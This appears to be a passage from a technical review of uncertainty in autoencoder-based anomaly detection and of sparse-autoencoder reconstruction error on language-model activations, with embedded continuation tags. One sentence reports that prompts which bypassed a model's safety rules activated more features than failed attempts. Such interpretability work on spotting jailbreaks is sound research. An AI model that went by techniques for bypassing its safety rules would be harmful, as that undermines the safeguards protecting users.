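| A | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.0458 | 0.0017 |

The total is 0.0458 + 0.0017 = 0.0475. Yong and Brintrup multiply it by four so that the largest possible value is 1, which gives 0.19 here.

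They call the average of p(1 − p) aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of p epistemic uncertainty. The variance of p reflects differences between plausible models. But the average of p(1 − p) depends only on where the error falls among the training errors. It doesn't measure noise, because they fix the noise variance at 1 for every feature and input. An input with p = 0.5 gets the maximum aleatoric uncertainty, 0.25, even if the data contain no noise, while a very noisy reading with p close to 1 gets almost none.

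The split also has no effect on which inputs have the highest total uncertainty. For any set of probabilities, the two parts add up to

(average p) · (1 − average p)

which is 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475 in the example. Two networks that both give 0.5 have a total of 0.25, all of it in the part called aleatoric. Two networks that give 0 and 1 have the same total, all of it epistemic. Abstaining where the total is high therefore just means abstaining where the average anomaly probability is close to 0.5. With a single network, this amounts to putting one cut-off below the threshold and one above it, and abstaining on errors between them.

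### Does abstaining improve the verdicts?

Yong and Brintrup tested this on 16 tasks. Eight used standard benchmark datasets, four involved faults in a hydraulic system, and four involved defective parts from a forging plant. They trained a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and the three Bayesian versions on normal examples, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

They measured accuracy as the geometric mean of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs accepted. They then withheld the most uncertain verdicts, at many rejection rates, and measured accuracy on the rest. To calculate the gain from rejection, they averaged these accuracies, weighting each by 100 minus the percentage rejected, and subtracted the accuracy without rejection. For example, if accuracy is 80% with no rejection and 90% after rejecting half the inputs, the weighted average is (100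 · 80 + 50 · 90)/150, or 83.3%. The gain is then 3.3 points, although rejecting half the inputs raised accuracy by 10 points.

The table gives the mean gains in percentage points for different measures of uncertainty. It includes the version of Perini and colleagues' method for clean training data.

| Measure of uncertainty | Benchmarks | Hydraulics | Forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +4.8 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
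| Average of p(1 − p) | +4.0 | +3.4 | +6.2 |
| Variance of p | +2.2 | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Perini and colleagues | 0.0 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Variance of the error | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The plain variance of the error is a poor guide to how sure the detector is. In the bearing example, it is 100 for the badly damaged bearing and 0.01 for the slightly worn one, so a detector that abstained when this variance was high would abstain on the badly damaged bearing first, even though that verdict is clearer. Converting errors to probabilities corrects this, because errors of 90 and 110 both become probabilities close to 1, which barely differ.

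Most of the benefit doesn't require several networks. The plain autoencoder, which has no variance between networks, gained 4.3, 2.9 and 6.3 points on the three groups, while the ensemble of ten gained 4.6, 3.2 and 6.5. The ensemble had a larger advantage in accuracy before any rejection, which was about 93.5% on the hydraulic tasks, compared with 85.2% for the plain autoencoder.

The forging results are the least certain because each of those tasks had only 51 training examples and 30 test examples. Seven of the test examples were anomalies, so catching one more raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points. When Yong and Brintrup measured accuracy by ROC-AUC instead, the mean gains from total uncertainty were smaller on all three groups, at 2.1, 2.3 and 3.1 points.

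Yong and Brintrup argue that the method of Perini and colleagues fails with large training sets because it raises a probability to the power of the number of training examples, which produces extreme values. With 1,000 training examples, an input with an average probability of 0.99 has a calculated uncertainty of only 0.00004. But the comparison may be unfair. The formula measures uncertainty relative to a threshold at the largest training error, while Yong and Brintrup propose a threshold at an average probability of 0.5, and an input can be far from one threshold and close to the other.

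### How much depends on the conversion

The results depended heavily on how Yong and Brintrup converted errors to probabilities. The table gives the percentage of runs in which rejecting uncertain verdicts improved accuracy, first with the plain conversion and then with the rescaling that sets p to zero for any error up to the training average.

| Conversion | Benchmarks | Hydraulics | Forging |
|---|---|---|---|
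| Empirical rank | 18.2 → 83.0 | 41.5 → 94.5 | 48.5 → 89.5 |
| Gaussian fit | 37.8 → 80.5 | 47.5 → 69.0 | 50.5 → 90.0 |
| Exponential fit | 16.2 → 82.5 | 48.5 → 89.0 | 41.0 → 44.0 |
| Min-max scaling | 45.8 → 50.0 | 22.0 → 25.5 | 50.5 → 61.5 |

With plain ranks, abstaining did not improve accuracy in more than four out of five benchmark runs, probably because the range of p treated as most uncertain was in the wrong place. Plain ranks spread p evenly over the normal inputs, so the 0.5 threshold flags about half of them. If a single network abstains whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75, this removes half of the normal inputs, but the detector still flags half of those that remain.

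Suppose 60% of training errors are no larger than their average, as in the previous section's example. Rescaling gives p = 0 to those 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold flags 20% of normal inputs. Abstaining when p is between 0.25 and 0.75 removes 20 of every 100 normal inputs, and the detector flags 10 of the remaining 80, so the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 12.5%.

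For their main results, Yong and Brintrup chose whichever fitted distribution (Gaussian, exponential or uniform) gave the highest weighted accuracy, the measure they also used to evaluate the method. Calculating that accuracy requires labelled anomalies, so someone with only normal data couldn't make the same choice and should expect smaller gains than those in the earlier table.

The benefit probably doesn't come only from this selection, because ranks don't require choosing a distribution, and after rescaling they improved results in at least 83% of runs on every group. But these percentages don't measure the size of the improvements, and the finding that rescaling helps also came from comparing results on labelled data.

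### Later detectors that abstain

Later work supports abstaining near the threshold, and none of it overturns these findings. But it doesn't test the split into two kinds of variance, and most of it uses scores other than an autoencoder's error.

Perini and Davis developed the earlier confidence method into a rule that needs no labels. The detector abstains unless the estimated chance that new training data would reverse its verdict is below e⁻³², or about one in 80 trillion. Over 34 datasets and 12 detectors, it still abstained on only 12.9% of inputs on average, because the chance of a reversal falls extremely fast with distance from the threshold.

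They measured the rule's benefit by how much it lowered the average penalty. A missed anomaly or a false alarm carried a penalty of 1, and a rejection carried a penalty equal to the share of anomalies in the data, so when 5% of the data were anomalous, 20 rejections counted as much as one mistake. The rule lowered the average penalty by about 19% compared with never rejecting. For the autoencoder, one of the 12 detectors, the average penalty was 0.126, the same to three decimal places as when they used the true labels to choose how much to reject. In about 5% of the experiments, the rule raised the penalty for a highly accurate detector because it always rejects something.

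These results look better than the near-zero gains that Yong and Brintrup found for the same confidence method on two of their three groups. But Perini and Davis used the version for training data that contain anomalies. This version places the doubtful zone around the threshold the detector uses. Their rule needs the expected share of anomalies as an input, and that share is zero when the training data are all normal.

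In *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) use a small labelled set to choose the range of scores in which their detector abstains. The detector examines infrared images of solar receivers, which absorb concentrated sunlight. It accepts an image that scores below a lower threshold, flags one that scores above an upper threshold, and refers anything in between to an expert. They test many pairs of thresholds and keep those for which the labelled images give strong evidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, after correcting for the number of pairs tested. From these they choose the pair with the smallest sum of the missed-anomaly, false-alarm and abstention rates.

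The method is meant to keep the false-alarm rate within the limit with a probability of at least 90%. Estievenart and colleagues also used the labelled images to decide when to stop training, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. Still, the detector kept false alarms under control with few abstentions on five months of data from one plant and six from another. It scores images by estimated density rather than reconstruction error because the researchers found anomalous images that a reconstruction-based detector reproduced well. Abstaining near the threshold wouldn't catch such images, since their reconstruction errors are far below it.

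*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes abstaining only because of epistemic uncertainty. The model's expected performance on an input is compared with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution of the data, and the model abstains if the expected gap is larger than the cost of abstaining. Suppose half of all machines with a certain reading are faulty. Even the ideal predictor would be wrong half the time, so a model that has learned this has no reason to abstain under this rule. Under the total-variance rule, it would abstain because it gives a fault a probability of 0.5. Which rule is better depends on whether the person who takes over has additional information. For example, a technician who can open the machine may be able to tell whether it is faulty, even when more data of the same kind would not help.

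Abstention has also helped detectors that don't use reconstruction. *ALARM* (2025) uses video-capable language models to find anomalies in videos recorded in homes. Rejecting the most uncertain videos gave better accuracy than rejecting videos at random, and accuracy was highest when the system rejected 25%. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026), abstaining on a fairly small share of predictions lowered the risk of bad decisions on artificial data.

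Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, show how easy it is to overestimate the safety of a detector that accepts only inputs with low enough scores. Such a detector is meant to keep the share of errors among the inputs it accepts within a limit. A common practice is to choose the highest cut-off that keeps that share within the limit on labelled calibration examples. With a 5% limit and 200 calibration examples, cut-offs chosen this way exceeded the limit on new simulated data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common anomalies were.

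Statistical bounds can account for chance variation in the calibration set, but they require many examples. To certify a 5% limit with 200 calibration examples, the best bound in the study would need at least 149 accepted examples with no errors. Zhou and Wang also tested four anomaly scores, including PCA's reconstruction error, on machine recordings, half of which were anomalous. The scores had ROC-AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.65. For limits of up to 20%, the certified detectors abstained on almost every recording.

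The bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. Zhou and Wang tested what happens when they don't, by calibrating on some types of machine and testing on others. The bound allowed a detector to exceed a 40% limit in at most 10% of trials, but one detector exceeded it in 63% of the trials that had valves among the new machines, and in none of the others.

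## Reconstruction error on the activations of language models

The autoencoders described so far reconstruct data such as images or sensor readings. Researchers also train autoencoders to reconstruct the internal state of another network, usually a language model. A large error then has more possible causes, because the two networks each have their own training data.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer updates the numbers using information from earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is the token's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

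A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a combination of a few features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts such as taste or negation. In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use in *At the Edge of Understanding*, an activation x has the code z and the reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

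‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The code has 65,536 features and Llama's activation has only 4,096 numbers, so the code has ample room to hold a copy of the activation. The second term discourages copying by penalizing every active feature. Other designs keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, would reconstruct it exactly. So would the third feature alone with strength 5, at a lower penalty. But if λ is 1, the best strength for the third feature is 4.5, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the added error. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), with a squared error of 0.25, even though the decoder could have produced (3, 4). The error therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the distance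 to the output set.

### Typos in children's stories

Suresh and colleagues wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder can detect text that is unfamiliar to a language model. They expected unfamiliar text to produce activations with a large reconstruction error, many active features, or both.

Text that is certainly unfamiliar to a large model is hard to find, so they trained a small one with 25 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't also change how the text splits into tokens. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations for the same stories.

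To make the stories unfamiliar, they chose a share of the words and put one typo in each. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. The number of different features active in a passage rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. In layer 6 of the model's eight layers, it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than when none did.

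They then combined the error and the features into what they call an energy score:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + sum over features of zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, one active in 10% has a weight of 2.2, and one active in half has a weight of 0. A feature active in more than half lowers the score.

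If features were independent and always had strength 0 or 1, the sum over features would be the negative log-probability of that combination of features, apart from a constant. The score therefore resembles the likelihood in probabilistic PCA, which also adds a code term to a residual term.

The mean score was 527.9 for clean stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The table shows how well three scores separated clean passages from passages with typos. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and Suresh and colleagues treat it as a sign of the model's confusion.

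| Score | ROC-AUC, typos in 20% of words | ROC-AUC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

A threshold two standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error for clean passages accepted 97.7% of clean passages and flagged 99.8% of passages with typos in 80% of their words. The results barely changed when Suresh and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from three other random starts, although the individual features differ between such runs.

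These tests don't separate unfamiliarity from complexity. Random typos make text less predictable, and both Shakespeare and modern poetry are more complex than a story for small children. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar data, as in the particle-jet experiments, would help separate the two. For example, one could train a language model and an autoencoder on Shakespeare and then test them on children's stories.

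### How much of this comes from the error?

Suresh and colleagues don't report how well reconstruction error alone detects typos. The 30% increase is in the number of features, and the ROC-AUCs are for the combined score. They report higher error on Shakespeare and poetry, but that doesn't show how much the error adds to detection.

The formula suggests that the error term may add little to the score. Because the error is divided by its median, the term adds about 1 for a typical token. If the mean score on clean text is 527.9, nearly all of it must come from the features. For the error alone to raise the mean to 568.7, it would have to grow to roughly 40 times the median. However, Suresh and colleagues say the two terms are on a similar scale, so they may have normalised the error differently in practice.

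Whether a strange activation raises the error or the number of features used also depends on the autoencoder's design. An autoencoder that always keeps exactly k features can't use more for a strange activation, so any extra difficulty has to appear in the error. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit can add features and keep the error small. Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders with a sparsity penalty because they needed the number of features to vary.

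Separate ROC-AUCs for the error, the feature term and their sum on the same passages would settle the question. Computing them would require no new training, because the combined score already uses both terms.

### Detecting unfamiliar images from sparse codes

Some detectors built on sparse autoencoders don't use reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train one autoencoder on the activations of each of several layers of an image classifier, then discard the decoders. For each class, they store the average code of its training images. A new image scores high if its codes point in nearly the same direction as the average codes of its predicted class, and a low score marks it as unfamiliar.

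They tested this method, called SAID, on two classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC of SAID and seven existing methods over eight sets of foreign images, including textures, handwritten digits and medical images.

| Detector | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
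| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.890 | 0.856 |
| Similarity to stored patterns (SHE) | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Largest classifier output | 0.753 | 0.872 |
| Energy of the classifier outputs | 0.708 | 0.871 |

SAID had a clear lead on the vision transformer but hardly any on ResNet-50. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 26.4% of foreign images on the transformer, compared with 33.9% for the best alternative. On ResNet-50 it missed 30.5%, slightly more than ViM's 29.3%.

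ViM is the closest of these methods to reconstruction error, because it combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the activation that PCA fails to reconstruct. But no detector in the comparison uses a sparse autoencoder's own error, so the results don't show whether that error would have done better or worse than the code.

Part of SAID's lead may come from using several layers. Adding earlier layers improved the nearest-neighbour detector more than it improved SAID. Intermediate layers helped most with images that differ in low-level detail, such as textures and corrupted photographs.

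### Why a linear formula predicts the error

The same activation always produces the same reconstruction error, so in principle one could calculate the error from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a very simple formula comes close. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted

squared error ≈ a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n + constant

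The formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared error on held-out activations. The paper's abstract gives this result as more than 90%.

They attribute much of the error to features the autoencoder hasn't learned. Suppose an autoencoder has no features for knitting or chess. The language model represents the two topics along perpendicular directions, with a strength of 2 for knitting and 3 for chess whenever they occur. The autoencoder reconstructs everything else perfectly.

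| Topics in the text | Squared error | 2 · (knitting strength) + 3 · (chess strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Knitting | 4 | 4 |
| Chess | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 13 | 13 |

The linear formula in the last column predicts the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues prove that a linear formula can always do this when the features are at right angles to each other and each one is either absent or present at a fixed strength. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

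On this account, a paragraph about chess has a large reconstruction error because the autoencoder lacks a chess feature. The language model may still predict text about chess well and assign nearly all of its probability to one next word.

But the error could be predictable and still be connected with uncertainty. A language model might represent its own uncertainty along some direction in its activations. A linear formula could then predict an error that rose with uncertainty just as well as one that rose when the text was about chess.

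Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from the model's loss, which measures how low a probability the model gave the actual next token, and from the number of active features, the size of the activation and the identity of the token. These all did much worse than the full activation, except that the token's identity was the best predictor in the first few layers.

This is the most direct evidence against reading the error as the model's uncertainty, but loss is a noisy measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its loss is 0.11 if the likely word comes next and 2.30 if the other one does. A model that gives each word 50% is more uncertain and has a loss of 0.69 either way, which is lower than the first model's loss when the unlikely word comes next. The relation between error and uncertainty could therefore be stronger than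 the weak relation between error and loss.

### What remains in the error

Missing features aren't the only source of error. Engels and colleagues divide it into three parts:

error vector = missing features + dense structure + mistakes introduced by the autoencoder

Dense structure is anything in the activation that a few features can't represent. The autoencoder also adds error when it gets the direction or strength of a learned feature wrong.

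A linear map used to predict the whole error vector, rather than just its size, explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map could predict shrank in wider autoencoders with the same average number of active features, while the rest stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that wider autoencoders learn some of the missing features but can't remove the other sources of error.

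Larger autoencoders also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a large error is not just an accident of one training run. The language model's activations for those tokens may be hard to express with a few features, or the autoencoders may share gaps because they had similar training data.

The encoder causes only a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the same decoder and number of active features but searched for a better code for each activation, and the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%.

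A later survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), questions how to interpret these figures. It points out that predictable structure needn't consist of interpretable features. It also warns against reading Engels and colleagues' result for error vectors, "about half", as a share of total variance. Engels and colleagues calculated the explained share for each coordinate and then averaged the shares. Suppose one coordinate has variance 100 and the map explains 10% of it, while another has variance 1 and the map explains 90%. The average is 50%, but the map explains only about 11% of the total variance.

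The part of the activations that a sparse network fails to reconstruct can still affect the language model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an analysis that traced how information flows from input to output in an 18-layer model. The analysis used transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a model's computations instead of reconstructing its activations. About 39% of the influence on the output passed through the transcoders' errors. This suggests that the error isn't meaningless noise, but it doesn't show that the error measures uncertainty about the output.

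### Gaps in the autoencoder's own training data

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, show that reconstruction error depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 models for medical text, mostly exam questions. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on general text, using the same models, the same layer and matching code sizes. Because the language model was the same in each comparison, the error can't measure only the language model's uncertainty.

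The medical autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance in activations for medical text than the general ones did. Less of their remaining error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if they had learned medical features that the general ones lacked. O'Neill and colleagues trained them for 49 million tokens on a collection of about 50 million, so the test text may have overlapped with the training text. This could account for some of the advantage.

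The same problem affects the larger experiment by Suresh and colleagues. They used an autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B that the company Goodfire had trained on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Llama was trained on a much larger and more varied body of text. Text that is rare in chat logs but common in Llama's training data could have a large reconstruction error even though Llama handles it well.

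With this autoencoder, clean children's stories had a mean energy score of 771.8, and the same stories with typos in 80% of the words had a mean of 858.9. The two sets of scores overlapped more than they did for the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data contained many typos. But people also make typos when they write to chatbots, so the autoencoder's training data probably contained them too.

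The small model doesn't resolve this question, because neither it nor its autoencoder had seen typos. One could train a second autoencoder on the small model's activations for stories with typos, without training the language model itself on those stories. If the second autoencoder's error were no higher on typos than on clean text, the original increase must have come from a gap in the first autoencoder's training. If the error stayed high, activations for typos must be intrinsically harder to reconstruct.

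### Does the score follow the model's uncertainty?

Suresh and colleagues compared their energy score with entropy on the same passages. The correlation between the two was only 0.09 when 20% of the words had typos, and 0.43 when 80% did.

Even the higher correlation may be weak evidence that the energy score measures uncertainty. Typos raise both the energy score and entropy, so mixing clean passages with passages full of typos would produce a correlation even if the two scores were unrelated within each group. If the groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the ROC-AUCs in the typo table imply correlations of about 0.07 and 0.44 from mixing alone, almost exactly the reported values. This calculation assumes that Suresh and colleagues included the clean passages, as their description suggests.

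Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what the model doesn't know. After "The girl's name was", a good model should spread its probabilities over many names. A score could therefore track epistemic uncertainty without tracking entropy closely.

Some evidence links the energy score to what the small model still had to learn. Suresh and colleagues sorted passages with typos into ten groups by score and trained a copy of the model further on each group. When 80% of the words had typos, training on the highest-scoring group gave a final loss about 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring group. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance gave a difference of about 1.6%, and sorting by entropy gave almost none. But the benefit was very small for Llama, and the experiment again used the combined score rather than the reconstruction error.

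They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as they added more typos. On a version of the test designed to avoid questions from the model's training data, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and increased the number of active features by about 10%. But typos may cause both changes even if the number of active features doesn't predict which individual questions the model gets wrong. The researchers also found more active features in prompts that bypassed a model's safety rules than in prompts that tried and failed.

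### Features for uncertainty and features for mistakes

A model's confidence doesn't always match whether its answer is correct. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features associated with uncertainty and with correctness. They gave MMLU questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the four answers. They counted a model as confident on the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest.

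They then compared how active each feature was on three groups of questions. A feature that was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones counted as an uncertainty feature. A feature that was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones counted as an incorrectness feature. A feature that met both criteria counted as confounded. In Llama they found 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 confounded features.

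Switching off a single uncertainty feature in Llama lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Most incorrectness features made almost no difference when switched off. Switching off 55 selected confounded features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205.

That fall in entropy isn't necessarily an improvement, because the change made the model much more confident but hardly more accurate. An average entropy of 0.205 implies that the model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 85% on average, but only 63% of its answers were right.

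Confounded features were more useful for predicting mistakes. Patel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three of these features from one middle layer of Llama, then let the system abstain when the estimated chance of a correct answer was too low.

| Minimum estimated chance of being correct | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 61.9% |
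| 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| 0.4 | 76.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |

Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when the system answered only 53% of the questions. However, this lost many correct answers, since the model would have been right on about 40% of the questions the system left unanswered. When the model was only given "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91.2% of the questions with an accuracy of just 63.7%.

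But the features didn't predict mistakes better than the model's own output. Their ROC-AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the entropy of the answers. Their advantage is that they are available partway through the model's computation. The incorrectness features distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, with an ROC-AUC near 0.5.

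The three categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. When Patel and colleagues divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in their category, and most of the others became confounded. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the features they found may be due to chance.

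*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. Features again predicted mistakes and uncertainty, but many also depended on the format of the prompt, the topic or the order of the answers. Changing the strength of selected features rarely corrected a wrong answer, and the direction of the effect varied with the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers.

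They also adapted *HalluSAE* (2026), which trains a classifier on sparse features to detect false statements by language models. About 95.5% of the features it used failed their check for such dependence. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because the check uses percentiles and some features will always fail. In their main selection procedure, a feature fails if it ranks in the top 20% on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, about 59% of all features would fail in a single setting. The rate for *HalluSAE* is still high, but much of it could result from how the check works.

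### Comparing the error with confidence and correctness

All three studies use the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, but none tests whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error predicts uncertainty or mistakes. When Patel and colleagues switch off a feature, they subtract only that feature's contribution and leave the reconstruction error in place, so their experiments can't show what the error contains.

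Their groups of questions would still make a good test. If the error measures the model's uncertainty, it should be larger for uncertain correct answers than for confident correct ones. If it measures something about mistakes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect, it should be larger for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones. If it mainly reflects gaps in the autoencoder, it should differ more between topics than between the groups in either comparison.

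The experiment would record four things for each question: the reconstruction error, the number of active features, the entropy of the answers and whether the model was right. One classifier would predict mistakes from entropy alone, and another from entropy and error together. The error would be useful only if the second classifier predicted mistakes better on new questions, because a model's own confidence is already quite informative. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-v3.2's entropy averaged 0.844 on correct answers and 1.567 on wrong ones, over 12,032 questions from a harder version of MMLU.

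Repeating the test with two autoencoders, trained on the same model's activations but for different text, would help separate the language model's gaps from the autoencoder's. A relation that appeared with only one autoencoder would probably reflect that autoencoder's training data. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' results suggest that the test should also vary the prompt format and the order of the answers.

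No one appears to have published this experiment. In the closest work, Engels and colleagues compared reconstruction error with loss but didn't measure whether answers were correct, and Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with entropy but didn't isolate the error.
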